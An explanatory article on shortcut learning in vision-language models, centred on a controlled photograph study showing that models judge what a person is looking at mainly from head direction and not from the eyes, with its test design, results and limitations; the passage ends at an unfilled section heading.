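# Shortcut learning from salient proxy cues in vision-language models

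## Hidden properties, visible cues and shortcuts

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some papers call it a multimodal large language model. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and guide robots, and also to answer questions about things an image doesn't show directly, such as where a person is looking, what someone across the table can see or what a hand is about to do. VLMs often answer such questions by relying on an easily visible feature that usually accompanies the right answer. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It is hard to notice because the answers are right as long as the feature and the truth agree.

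In a photograph, a man sits at a table with a cup on one side and a key on the other. His head faces the cup, but his eyes are turned to the key. What he is looking at is a hidden property, because the photograph does not show it directly, as it shows the colour of the cup. The diagnostic cue is the position of the iris in the eye, which the viewer must read against the angle of the head, since the same iris position can indicate different gaze directions at different head angles. The direction of the head is a proxy cue. It is larger and easier to see than the iris and usually agrees with it, but it does not determine where the man is looking. A picture in which head and eyes agree is a congruent test item, while this one is incongruent because the head points to the wrong object. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*,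 photographed scenes of both kinds and found that VLMs' answers were biased towards the direction of the head.

### From image to answer

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, describe four steps by which a model usually answers a question about an image. The model cuts the image into a grid of square patches, and a neural network called the vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers. A connector converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format as the word fragments a language model processes. The model places the image tokens before the question's tokens. The language model then produces the answer one token at a time. Some recent models have no separate encoder; *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) lists Gemma 4 12B among them.

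No step in this route treats an eye differently from a patch of wall, and several steps compress the image. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one token, so with patches 16 pixels wide, one token covers 32 by 32 pixels (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Online services may also shrink a large photograph before the model receives it. According to *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), current Claude models receive a 4000 by 3000 pixel picture at 2212 by 1659, and each token covers a square 28 pixels wide.

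Suppose the man's head in such a picture is 300 pixels wide and each iris is 24. After the shrinking, the head spans about six tokens and each iris just under half of one. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, compresses images more. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them into 256 tokens. If the whole photograph has to fit within 896 pixels of width, each iris spans a tenth of a token.

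Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measured how many tokens wide targets must be for a model to find half of them. The figure ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28 depending on the model, so some models would find an iris half a token wide and others would not. Judging where the iris sits within the eye is presumably harder than finding it. But a token is a long list of numbers and can carry detail finer than its own width. In Vohra and Xu's reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash made out letters 0.15 of a token tall. Information can also move away from the token where it entered. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, traced which image tokens drive a model's answer and often found them outside the region the question was about. Small regions such as eyes may contribute little, but the token count alone does not prove that they contribute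 nothing.

### Shortcut learning

The framing comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped a scattered set of failures under one name. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed to recognise them on a beach. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to tell hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

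In a simpler demonstration of their own, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same layout very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training data favors that rule over the others.

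Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones of the same kind. A shortcut also works on those new examples, so detecting it requires a test set with a different composition.

The idea has a formal version. Let Y be the hidden property, E the diagnostic cue and Z the proxy. Mutual information, written I(Y; Z), measures how much knowing Z tells about Y, and it is zero when Z tells nothing. Shortcut learning needs two conditions:

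- In the training data, I(Y; Z) > 0: the proxy is statistically dependent on the target.
- The learned rule computes its answer from Z and hardly changes when E changes, although E is what settles the answer.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, use a definition of this form for robots, where a visual cue such as the camera angle replaces the spoken instruction. If training always paired task A with view A and task B with view B, their test pairs task A with view B and task B with view A. In the gaze case, the proxy replaces other visual evidence rather than an instruction, and the equivalent test shows the head turned towards the cup and the eyes on the key.

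The adaptation needs one correction because head direction, unlike the robot's camera angle, is relevant to the right answer. It is real evidence about gaze, and the best available when sunglasses hide the eyes. The mistake is to rely on the head when the eyes are visible and point elsewhere. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) defines spurious correlation in a way that allows for relevant cues. A correlation is spurious when a rule uses only some of the features that determine the answer and still predicts it better than chance. In the paper's example, the question is how many red squares lie left of a blue circle. If every red square in the dataset lies left of the circle, a model can ignore "left of", count all the red squares and always be right.

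A toy example with invented numbers shows how this affects test scores. Every picture has two objects, and head and eyes agree in 95% of the training pictures.

| Rule | Similar pictures (95% agree) | Half agree | None agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the head | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Follow the eyes, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the eyes, misread one picture in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |
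| Guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On similar pictures, the head-only rule is right 95 times in 100. It is more accurate than a rule that uses the eyes but sometimes misreads them, so training that rewards accuracy will favour the head at first. Reading the eyes perfectly would raise accuracy by five percentage points, all from the 5 pictures in 100 where head and eyes disagree.

In the middle column, the head-only rule and guessing both score 50%, so the overall score cannot distinguish them. Splitting the score by item type can, because the head-only rule scores 100% on congruent items and 0% on incongruent items, while guessing scores 50% on both. In the last column, where there are two objects and the head and eyes never agree, the rule "choose whatever the head does not face" scores 100% without using the eyes. A test therefore needs both congruent and incongruent items.

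### Why an easy cue can beat a reliable one

In the toy example, the model relies on the head for as long as the eyes are hard to read. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) goes further, showing that a network can rely on an easy cue over a more reliable one. The paper distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

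Hermann and colleagues built artificial inputs from two cues so that they could vary a cue's predictiveness and its availability independently. The core cue indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut cue did so equally often or less. They made the shortcut more available by scaling it up so that it filled more of the input. Since the two cues were correlated and neither was perfect, even an ideal classifier would use both to some degree, so they counted only reliance beyond the statistical optimum as shortcut bias. When both cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. They still relied on the shortcut more than was optimal when it was right only 85% of the time but 64 times as large in scale. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, and purely linear ones showed little.

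A second experiment is closer to the case of heads and eyes. The cues were the colours of a circle and a square, and each cue's availability was the size of its shape in the picture. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less predictive cue. The same happened with photographs of birds, where the background was the proxy. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose on congruent pictures and fell on incongruent ones, by more than the statistics justified. Reducing the background's area raised accuracy on incongruent pictures again.

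Hermann and colleagues also derive the trade-off for a simplified network with one hidden layer. In that network, the cue with the larger product a × μ has more influence, where a is the cue's scale (its availability) and μ rises with its predictivity. A cue that is right 95% of the time has a μ of about 1.64, and one that is right 99% of the time has a μ of about 2.33. If the head is right 95% of the time and the eyes 99%, allowing for some blurred pictures, the head has more influence once it is about 1.4 times as available as the eyes. That ratio looks easy to reach because the iris is one-twelfth as wide as the head, but the theorem rests on several approximations and predicts only the direction of the bias.

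None of these networks is a VLM, so we can apply the result to VLMs only by analogy. The robot study also gives reason for caution about explaining shortcuts by training data alone. Gerigk and colleagues trained several robot models on the same demonstrations, and some relied heavily on the visual shortcut while others, built on a different VLM, did not follow it at all.

### Four explanations of a wrong answer

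Given the photograph of the man, a VLM answers "the cup". This error has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

The model may be guessing. If so, its accuracy over many pictures will be at chance level (50% with two objects, 33% with three), and its wrong answers will not depend on where the head points.

The model may also fail to perceive the cue because a small detail, such as the iris, was lost when the image was converted into tokens. Enlarging the detail is one way to check. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues did this with questions about writing in photographs. Where the writing filled less than 0.5% of the image, the older model BLIP-2 answered 12% correctly, and 56% once it also received a close-up. GPT-4o went from 66% to 76%. The models they examined internally gave extra weight to the right region even when they answered wrongly, so they had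 more trouble reading the detail than finding it. Newer models also benefit from enlargement. Vohra and Xu raised the accuracy of current Claude and Gemini models on small objects by 11 to 14.5 points by also sending the photograph in tiles. When a detail was lost, the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of cases and the Claude models in 5% to 9%. A proxy is one possible source of these confident answers.

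If the model uses head direction as a proxy for gaze, it errs by choosing the object that the head faces. When the head and eyes point to different objects (incongruent items), its accuracy can therefore fall well below chance, which random guessing would not produce. The model may still be failing to perceive the eyes, since it may fall back on the head when it receives no usable eye detail.

The remaining possibility is that the model holds the right information but does not use it. Researchers cannot detect this from answers alone, so they examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on those activations to test whether a piece of information can be read from them. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) applies probes to 83 cases in which altering the image barely affected a model's answer. Using the vision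 encoders' activations, the probes distinguished altered from original images with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79. This is moderate, since guessing would score about 0.5, but it shows that the encoders, the model's first stage, preserved some information about the change.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Over 197 pairs, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the edited ones. The proxy is a familiar fact, such as that ostriches have two legs. Yet in about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a probe somewhat more flexible than a linear one found strong evidence of the true number in the middle layers. This does not prove that the model uses the true number, and testing whether it does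 requires an intervention.

Steering is one such intervention. Researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. Zhou and colleagues used a similar method, replacing activations from the ordinary picture with those from the edited one. Replacing them in the early and middle layers hardly changed the answer, while replacing them in the late layers shifted it towards the true count.

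Fine-tuning changes the model itself through additional training on a smaller, targeted dataset. It raised the same model's accuracy on a set of the edited pictures from 11.6% to 65.2%. This shows that the model can learn to give the right answers, but not whether training taught it to extract new information or to use information it already had.

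## Telling eyes from head in a controlled gaze test

Internet pictures are a poor test of whether a model reads the eyes or the head, because in many of them head direction is enough to find the right answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore took their own photographs for *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, whose final version appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

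### The photographs

The main study uses 1,360 photographs of one man sitting at a table with two, three or four objects in a row in front of him. In each photograph, he looks at exactly one of them. He is alone, and behind him is either a bare blue wall or a white wall with a decorative canvas. The objects come from a pool of 11 and appear in 13 combinations. The researchers removed every picture in which he was blinking and showed the photographs to the models at 448 by 448 pixels.

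The photographs fall into three conditions, which differ in how the man moved his head. In the natural condition, he turned it however he liked, as long as he could look comfortably at the object he had been assigned. The researchers have no record of which object his head faced. In the congruent condition, he turned both his head and his eyes to the same object, adjusting his head until he felt sure the two were aligned. In the incongruent condition, he then kept his head there and moved only his eyes, looking at the other objects one by one.

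Suppose tulips, a toy bunny and a kettle stand on the table from left to right, and the man's head faces the tulips. This head position gives a congruent photograph, with his eyes on the tulips, and two incongruent ones, with his eyes on the bunny and on the kettle. The three pictures differ only in the eyes, so any systematic change in a model's answer must be due to them, and a model whose answer never changes is not using them. The man looked up at the ceiling before each new head position so that the previous pose would not affect the next.

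The researchers also varied the number of objects, the spacing between them (three levels) and the camera's position (in front of the man, to his left or to his right). How these variables affect difficulty depends on which cue a viewer uses.

### Questions and repetitions

Each photograph came with the multiple-choice question "Which object is this person looking at?", with the objects' names as options in random order. Most earlier gaze tests ask for the coordinates of the point the person is looking at. Zhang and colleagues avoided that format because it penalises an answer that is on the right object but away from the point a human labeller marked.

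The test used 16 versions of the prompt, covering every combination of three differences: whether the prompt stated that the person was looking at one of the objects, whether it listed the objects in order from left to right, and what advice it gave. A quarter of the versions gave no advice. The rest told the model to focus on the eyes, to find the eyes and trace the line of sight, or to imagine how the eyes would look for each object and pick the best match. Every version told the model to guess if it did not know and to answer with only the letter.

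The variation in prompts rules out some simple explanations for a low score. Listing the objects from left to right, which should help a model that can't match the word "kettle" to the kettle, improved accuracy significantly for only two models, by 2% for GPT-5.2 and 1.5% for GPT-4o. Advice on how to solve the task, including telling the models to focus on the eyes, should help a model that takes "looking at" to mean "facing". It made no significant difference to any VLM except InternLM-XComposer2, a small open model, where the difference was 0.8%.

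The final paper by Zhang and colleagues gives two figures for the number of repetitions per photograph. The introduction gives 10, while the method section gives 16, one for each prompt version, for a total of 21,760 answers per model. Sixteen is the figure to use because it matches both the list of prompts and the total. The 10 is probably left over from an earlier version, *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), in which five models answered ten times for each of 900 photographs.

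Those 900 photographs of two actresses became the pilot set, and none of them was reused in the main study. Before the main study, the researchers pre-registered (publicly filed) the design, photographs, number of trials and statistical analysis plan. Pre-registration makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it gives the most striking result.

### Measuring how wrong an answer is

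Accuracy does not distinguish a near miss from an answer at the far end of the table, so Zhang and colleagues defined a finer measure called Wrongness. It is the distance between the chosen object and the right one, divided by the largest distance possible in that photograph. The distance is zero if the two objects are the same, and otherwise one plus the number of objects between them.

If the man is looking at the second of four objects in a row, counting from the left, and a model chooses the third, its answer is at a distance of 1 from the right one. The worst possible answer, the fourth object, is at a distance of 2, so Wrongness is 1/2. Choosing the first object would also give 1/2, the fourth would give 1, and the second would give 0. A model that guesses at random therefore averages (1/2 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 4 = 1/2.

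Guessing does not always average 1/2. With three objects and the man looking at the middle one, both wrong answers are as wrong as possible, and a guesser averages 2/3. The statistical analysis has to correct for this, and it does so on the scale of log-odds, where a proportion p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). For each VLM, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

log-odds of Wrongness = log-odds expected from guessing + effects of camera position, spacing, number of objects and condition

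The equation also has terms for each photograph, prompt and set of objects, so a few odd pictures can't produce an effect on their own. Because the equation includes the guessing term, the other effects measure how far a model departs from guessing.

### Test 1: the gap between models and people

The first of the study's four tests compares the models' overall performance with people's. In a preliminary round, 111 VLMs each answered a question about each of the 900 pilot photographs once. Random guessing would score about 42% on that set, averaged over pictures with two, three and four objects, and 94 of the models did not do significantly better than chance. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 50%, according to Zhang and colleagues' project page. Human participants scored 89%.

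With 900 answers per model, a score has to reach roughly 45% to be significantly above the 42% expected from chance, so some of the 94 models that fell short of significance may still have done slightly better than guessing. The earlier version of the paper reported that the models chose each answer option almost equally often, as guessers would. People, by contrast, tended to choose the object next to the right one when they were wrong.

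The size of the human sample also differs between accounts. In the earlier version, the researchers recruited 79 people online, excluded 13 who failed an attention check and one outlier, and reported 91% accuracy for the remaining 65. The final paper reports 89% accuracy for 59 participants, including those who failed an attention check. The project page lists 65 participants and 89% accuracy. The final paper's figures should take precedence, although it does not explain how the sample changed. The best model scores about 40 points below humans whichever accuracy figure is used.

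The main study focused on five VLMs, most of them strong performers in the earlier rounds or successors to those models, plus GPT-5.2 as a recent commercial model. For comparison, the researchers added two systems built for gaze. GazeLLE is a vision model trained to locate what people are looking at. Moondream2 is a small VLM with a separate gaze function, which the researchers used instead of asking the question in words. The table gives accuracy in the natural condition.

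| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (pilot photographs) | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GazeLLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| Moondream2 (gaze function) | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

With four objects, people score 51 points above guessing and GPT-5.2 only 6. The other two VLMs, GLM-4.6V-Flash and InternLM-XComposer2, score in the same range as GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 came out well over a year after this version of GPT-4o but is hardly better, except with three objects, where it scores five points higher.

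The human scores in the table come from the pilot photographs, which the researchers consider about as hard as the main set. GPT-4o's results support this, because its scores on the two sets are within a few points of each other when there are three or four objects. With two objects, it scored somewhat higher on the main set (65% against 58%), so if anything the comparison favors the models.

GazeLLE and Moondream2 both reach human level on GazeFollow, a widely used benchmark of everyday pictures from the internet. On photographs that require a viewer to look closely at the eyes, they do better than the general-purpose models but remain well below people.

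### What spacing and camera position reveal

The variables that make the task harder provide evidence about how a model arrives at its answers, which a low score alone does not show.

All the models did worse when the objects stood closer together, which Zhang and colleagues call the proximity effect. This rules out pure guessing, because spacing wouldn't affect a guesser's accuracy. It also counts against the idea that the models recall similar pictures from their training data, because moving the same objects a little closer together barely changes how familiar the scene looks. The models evidently estimate some kind of direction from the picture, and a rough estimate is less useful when the candidates are close together. But the effect would be the same whether that rough estimate came from the head or the eyes.

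Camera position is more informative. The eyes look less different from one gaze target to the next when seen from the side than from the front, but the direction of the head is still easy to see. Someone who relies on the eyes should therefore do worse on side views (the view effect), while relying on the head need not cause this drop. People showed the view effect clearly in the pilot. In the main study, GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and InternLM did not, and neither did GazeLLE or Moondream2. This is consistent with the models relying mostly on the head.

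GPT-5.2 is the exception, as it did worse on side views (p < 0.0001). This could mean that it uses the eyes, but it could also mean that it is bad at following a direction through three-dimensional space from that angle, which would hurt a model that follows the head too. To separate these explanations, a test would need to change the eyes while the head stays still and check whether the answers change.

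### Five ways of combining head and eyes

Zhang and colleagues set out five possible patterns in advance and use the four tests to sort models among them. A *gaze-competent* model matches people, so Test 1 finds no gap. An *eye-aware* model is less precise than people but has no heavy bias towards the head. The other three patterns involve such a bias. A *head-only* model largely ignores the eyes or fails to use them. A *head-dominant* model relies on the head because it can read the eyes only roughly, so the eyes shift its answers only somewhat in the right direction. An *eye-head ambivalent* model can identify both the object of the gaze and the object the head faces, but not which of them the question is about, so it picks between them effectively at random.

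Ambivalent and head-only models would need different fixes. An ambivalent model would already be able to use the eyes, so it might only need a clearer definition of "looking at". A head-only model would have to learn to use the eyes.

### Test 2: bias towards the head

The second test has four parts, and Zhang and colleagues count a model as heavily biased towards the head if at least three are positive.

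The first part (2.1) uses incongruent photographs with three or four objects and includes only answers that name either the object the head faces or the object the eyes are on. A model with no preference would split these answers evenly. GPT-5.2 chose the object the head faces in 62% of them when the objects were far apart and 52% when they were close together. Qwen3-VL chose it 57% of the time. The results for GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL, GazeLLE and Moondream2 count as positive. GLM-4.6V chose it 51.6% of the time, too close to an even split to count as positive, and GPT-4o and InternLM were also negative.

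Part 2.2 compares sets of two to four photographs that differ only in where the eyes point. The scene, camera position, head position and prompt stay the same within a set, but the right answer is different for each photograph. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer to every photograph in about 58% of sets, compared with about 20% for guessing. In 29% of all sets, the repeated answer was the object the head faced, compared with about 10% for guessing. The other VLMs gave similar results.

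These figures are clearer evidence of insensitivity to the eyes than of reliance on the head. In half of the cases where GPT-5.2 stuck to one answer, that answer was not the object the head faced. Either the model misjudged the head's direction or something else in the scene led it to choose that object.

In the third part (2.3), every model did better when head and eyes agreed. GPT-5.2 was right on 45% of these congruent photographs and 28% of the incongruent ones. A small part of this difference arises because the incongruent set has a larger share of photographs with more objects, which are harder. For each head position, a scene with four objects yields three incongruent photographs, while a scene with two yields one. If scenes with two, three and four objects were equally common and the head faced each object in turn, guessing would score 33% on the congruent set and 30% on the incongruent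 one. That would account for 3 of the 17 points, and the statistical analysis corrects for it.

GPT-5.2 got only 45% of the congruent photographs right, though a model that relied on the head alone and read its direction perfectly would get all of them right. Bias towards the head explains why GPT-5.2 did worse on incongruent photographs, at 28%, but it can't explain so many errors on photographs where the head gives the right answer. GPT-5.2 must also be reading the direction of the head poorly.

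Part 2.4 keeps the gaze target fixed and varies the head direction. If the man looks at the kettle while his head turns from the bunny to the tulips, a head-biased model's answers should also drift away from the kettle. Every model tested showed this drift. For GPT-5.2, each step of distance between head and gaze raised the odds of Wrongness by about 10%. This effect is highly statistically significant but not very large. One step would raise a Wrongness of 0.40 to about 0.42.

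The effect in 2.4 was stronger when the objects were farther apart. One explanation is that even a rough estimate of head direction clearly favours one of two widely spaced objects, so a preference for the head shows up in the answers. When the objects almost touch, random errors hide the same preference. This explanation is simpler and fits better than Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that models may rely more on the head in difficult cases, because by their own definition of spacing, photographs with widely spaced objects are the easier ones. It is also close to their explanation for the drop from 62% to 52% in part 2.1.

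Parts 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 were positive for every model, so every model meets the threshold of three, including those that were negative in 2.1. But the four parts are not equally strong evidence. A person who reads the eyes well but not perfectly might also do somewhat better when the head and eyes agree, since the head is real evidence about gaze. That would produce a positive result in 2.3 and perhaps in 2.4. It is much harder to see how a viewer who uses the eyes could, for most sets of photographs, give the same answer throughout the set while the eyes move from object to object. The case for a heavy bias therefore rests mainly on 2.2, with added support from 2.1 for the models that were positive there.

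### Test 3: do the eyes have any effect?

A model can be biased towards the head and still use the eyes to some extent. In Test 3, the man's head stays facing the tulips while his gaze moves from the tulips to the bunny and then to the kettle. If the model uses the eyes at all, its answers should on average also move away from the tulips, even if they don't get as far as the kettle.

The answers of GPT-4o, InternLM, GLM-4.6V and Moondream2 did move. Those of Qwen3-VL and GazeLLE did not.

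GPT-5.2's result was borderline. When the objects were far apart, each step of the eyes away from the head's object raised the odds of a more distant answer by about 5% (p = 0.028). Averaged over all spacings, the effect just missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.054), and Zhang and colleagues recorded a negative result. From an average relative distance of 0.40, a 5% increase in the odds adds only about 0.01, so if GPT-5.2 uses the eyes at all, they have very little influence on its answers.

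GPT-5.2's worse performance on side views is more likely due to trouble judging directions from the side than to the eyes being harder to see. If the model had been relying on the eyes, moving them should have noticeably changed its answers, but it hardly did.

### Test 4: a rough reading or a coin toss

Test 4 applies to models whose answers respond to the eyes. It separates the head-dominant pattern from the ambivalent one by measuring how often a model names the object the head faces as the eyes turn farther away from that object.

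In an invented example, four objects stand in a row and the head faces the first. An ambivalent model detects exactly where the head and the eyes point, and when they point to different objects, it picks one at random with equal probability. It names the first object 100% of the time when the eyes are also on it, and 50% of the time when the eyes move to the second. The rate stays at 50% when the eyes move to the third or fourth object, because the model is still choosing between two known candidates.

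A head-dominant model detects eye direction only coarsely, so it registers large shifts more reliably than small ones. It therefore names the first object less often as the eyes move farther from it, perhaps 80% of the time when they are on the second object, 60% when they are on the third, and 40% when they are on the fourth. A head-only model does not use eye direction at all, so its rate is the same wherever the eyes point.

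GPT-4o fits the head-dominant pattern best. With three objects, it named the head's object less often when the eyes were two places away than when they were one place away (p = 0.007). With four objects, the rate also fell between two places and three (p = 0.034). InternLM showed the drop with three objects but not the one with four. Its rate did not fall between zero places and one, where an ambivalent model's rate would fall most, so Zhang and colleagues judged it more likely to be head-dominant than ambivalent. For GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, the rate did not change with distance, consistent with their negative results in Test 3.

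The researchers left GLM-4.6V unclassified. Its answers changed with eye direction in Test 3, but how often it named the object the head faced in Test 4 followed neither pattern. The table shows the results that differed between models.

| | Prefers the head's object (2.1) | Answers move with the eyes (3) | Pattern in Test 4 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | yes | no | neither | head-only |
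| Qwen3-VL-30B | yes | no | neither | head-only |
| GazeLLE | yes | no | neither | head-only |
| GPT-4o | no | yes | head-dominant | head-dominant |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | no | yes | head-dominant | head-dominant |
| Moondream2 | yes | yes | head-dominant | head-dominant |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | no | yes | neither | unclear |

No model was classified as gaze-competent, eye-aware or ambivalent. The absence of ambivalent models makes it unlikely that these systems detect where the eyes point but misinterpret the question. The small effect of the advice in the prompts suggests the same conclusion.

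The labels in the table are less clear-cut than they look. "Head-only" means that the study did not detect an influence of the eyes, and GPT-5.2 was a close call. A head-only model may also follow the head unreliably, as GPT-5.2 did when it scored 45% on congruent photographs. For Qwen3-VL, the planned statistical model was unreliable in part 2.1, so the researchers used a simpler test. Still, these results show no sign that OpenAI's models got better at reading eyes between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, since of the two, only GPT-4o gave answers that responded to the eyes.

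### What the design leaves open

The most important gap is that no people took the incongruent test. The 59 participants saw only pilot photographs, in which the actresses turned their heads naturally. They scored 89%, which shows that people can solve such pictures, and their view effect suggests that they use the eyes. But nobody knows how far their accuracy would drop on photographs in which the man's head faces the tulips and his eyes are on the kettle, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between 45% and 28% is a fault and how much is the ordinary effect of conflicting evidence. Human answers to the incongruent photographs would give a reference point, as the ideal classifier did in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

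The main study also has only one actor. Using one face ensures that any change in the eyes comes from the gaze and not from a different person. But eyes differ in shape, colour and make-up, and a model might do better or worse with other faces. The pilot used two actresses, one pictured with false eyelashes and coloured contact lenses, and gave similar overall scores. It had no controlled head positions, so the head bias has been measured on only one man. His head direction is known only from instructions and his own sense of where he was facing. Small errors in it would add noise to the results of Tests 2 to 4, but they would not by themselves create a bias towards the head.

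Nobody has measured how often head and eyes disagree in everyday life, which Zhang and colleagues name as a primary limitation. They expect small disagreements to be common, because moving the eyes takes less effort than turning the head, so people often glance at an object next to the one they face. Larger disagreements are rarer. A model with a head bias could therefore do quite well on ordinary pictures, as GazeLLE does on GazeFollow, and the 28% does not estimate how often GPT-5.2 would go wrong in use. The researchers argue that a system that does well in everyday scenes but badly on these simple ones lacks the underlying skill and will fail when the other clues are missing. This is a reasonable defence of the test, but how much such failures matter in practice depends on how often head and eyes disagree.

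The prompts told the models they didn't need to report any reasoning, and GPT-5.2 returned only letters. Some models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, but we can't tell from these results whether that would help here. The available evidence is inconclusive. The o1 model, which reasons internally before it answers, scored highest of the 111 models in the preliminary round, but its 50% was only 8 points above guessing. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) note that step-by-step prompting has had mixed results with images and can even lower accuracy when the model is unsure of what it sees. If usable information about the eyes never reaches the reasoning stage, reasoning for longer won't help.

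### Newer models

The study used a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, and no published work appears to have run the same tests on a later model. Several gaze benchmarks from 2026 are related but don't show how a later model would do on those tests. Wang and colleagues found that current VLMs were far behind specialised gaze systems at marking the exact point a person is looking at, but much closer to them at judging relations between people, such as whether two people are looking at each other. They used existing datasets, including GazeFollow, where a system can do well by following head direction.

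The questions in *LookAnything* (2026) include whether a person is looking at the camera and whether what they are looking at is closer to the camera than their head is. A model could often answer these from the direction of the head too, so a good score would not show whether it reads the eyes. *Gaze4HRI* (2026) includes recordings, filmed from a robot's viewpoint, in which head and gaze conflict, but it tests specialised systems that estimate gaze direction in 3D, not VLMs.

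## Why models follow the head, and what training changes

The tests with controlled head positions show that VLMs rely too much on the head, but they don't explain why. Zhang and colleagues consider seven other explanations before settling on training data as the most likely main cause. Their evidence largely rules out three: that the models cannot match names to objects, that they misunderstand the question, and that they lose points when software interprets their answers. It shows at most that none of the other four (image resolution, attention to small regions, patch processing and model size) is the sole cause.

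### Naming, instructions and answer matching

Giving the models a list of the objects in order helped little, which is evidence against the idea that they fail to match names to objects. Zhang and colleagues also had Moondream3, a VLM with 9 billion parameters, locate named objects in the photographs, and it gave a wrong position in only 25 of 8,000 cases. This evidence is indirect because Moondream3 was not one of the models under test, but the objects are ordinary and in plain view, and a larger model is unlikely to do much worse.

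The models are also unlikely to have misunderstood the question, since advice to focus on the eyes barely changed the results and no model alternated between the object the person was looking at and the object the head faced. Instructions may matter more when a model writes out its analysis, which the gaze test did not ask for. In their EyeVLM benchmark, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to mark the point a person was looking at. Its average error in direction was 48.5 degrees with a basic prompt, 36.2 when asked for step-by-step analysis, and 30.7 with two worked examples. However, the worked examples rely mostly on the direction of the head, face and body, so the model may have improved without making better use of the eyes.

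Errors in answer matching could also lower a score. When a model replied in free text, software matched the reply to an option. If that failed, a language model tried, and then the researchers did. GPT-5.2 returned only letters, so its replies needed no interpretation. In the main study, only three replies could not be interpreted, all from InternLM.

### Resolution, attention, patches and model size

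Shrinking the photographs to 448 by 448 pixels may have blurred the eyes. But people saw the pilot photographs at that size and solved most of them, so the pixels hold enough information for a human viewer. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 at higher resolutions, using 100 photographs chosen at random from the main study:

| Width and height | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
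| 448 pixels | 39% | 36.6% to 41.4% |
| 896 pixels | 34% | 24.7% to 43.3% |
| 1,024 pixels | 39% | 29.4% to 48.6% |

Higher resolution brought no visible improvement, but the intervals there are wide. Their width is consistent with one answer per photograph, compared with 16 at the original size. The interval at 1,024 pixels includes a gain of nine points. The sample also mixes all three conditions, so a gain limited to incongruent photographs could go unnoticed. An enlarged crop of the face would be a more direct test, since close-ups helped models read small writing in experiments by Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues.

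Difficulty attending to small regions such as the eyes can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also read the head's direction poorly, and the head takes up far more of the picture. The model may have trouble separating that direction from the head's other features.

The argument about patches is weaker. Zhang and colleagues think that the loss of eye detail when patches become tokens probably contributes to the bias, but they argue that it can't be the sole cause because GazeLLE, the specialised gaze model, also follows the head. But GazeLLE processes patches too. Its image encoder divides a 448-pixel picture into a 32 by 32 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide (Ryan, Bati and colleagues, 2024, *Gaze-LLE*). The comparison shows that the bias can arise without a language model, but it provides little evidence about patches. A model that learned to use the eyes while its encoder stayed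 the same would be better evidence, because the patches must already have carried some of the information.

Model size did not predict accuracy among 106 of the VLMs in the preliminary round, and neither did release date among 75 of them. In both cases, a linear fit explained less than 3% of the variation. However, most of these models scored close to chance, which left little variation for size to explain. Increasing model size up to 100 billion parameters did not solve the problem, but the analysis excluded models with an estimated size above that, so it can't rule out an effect in much larger models.

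### The training-data hypothesis

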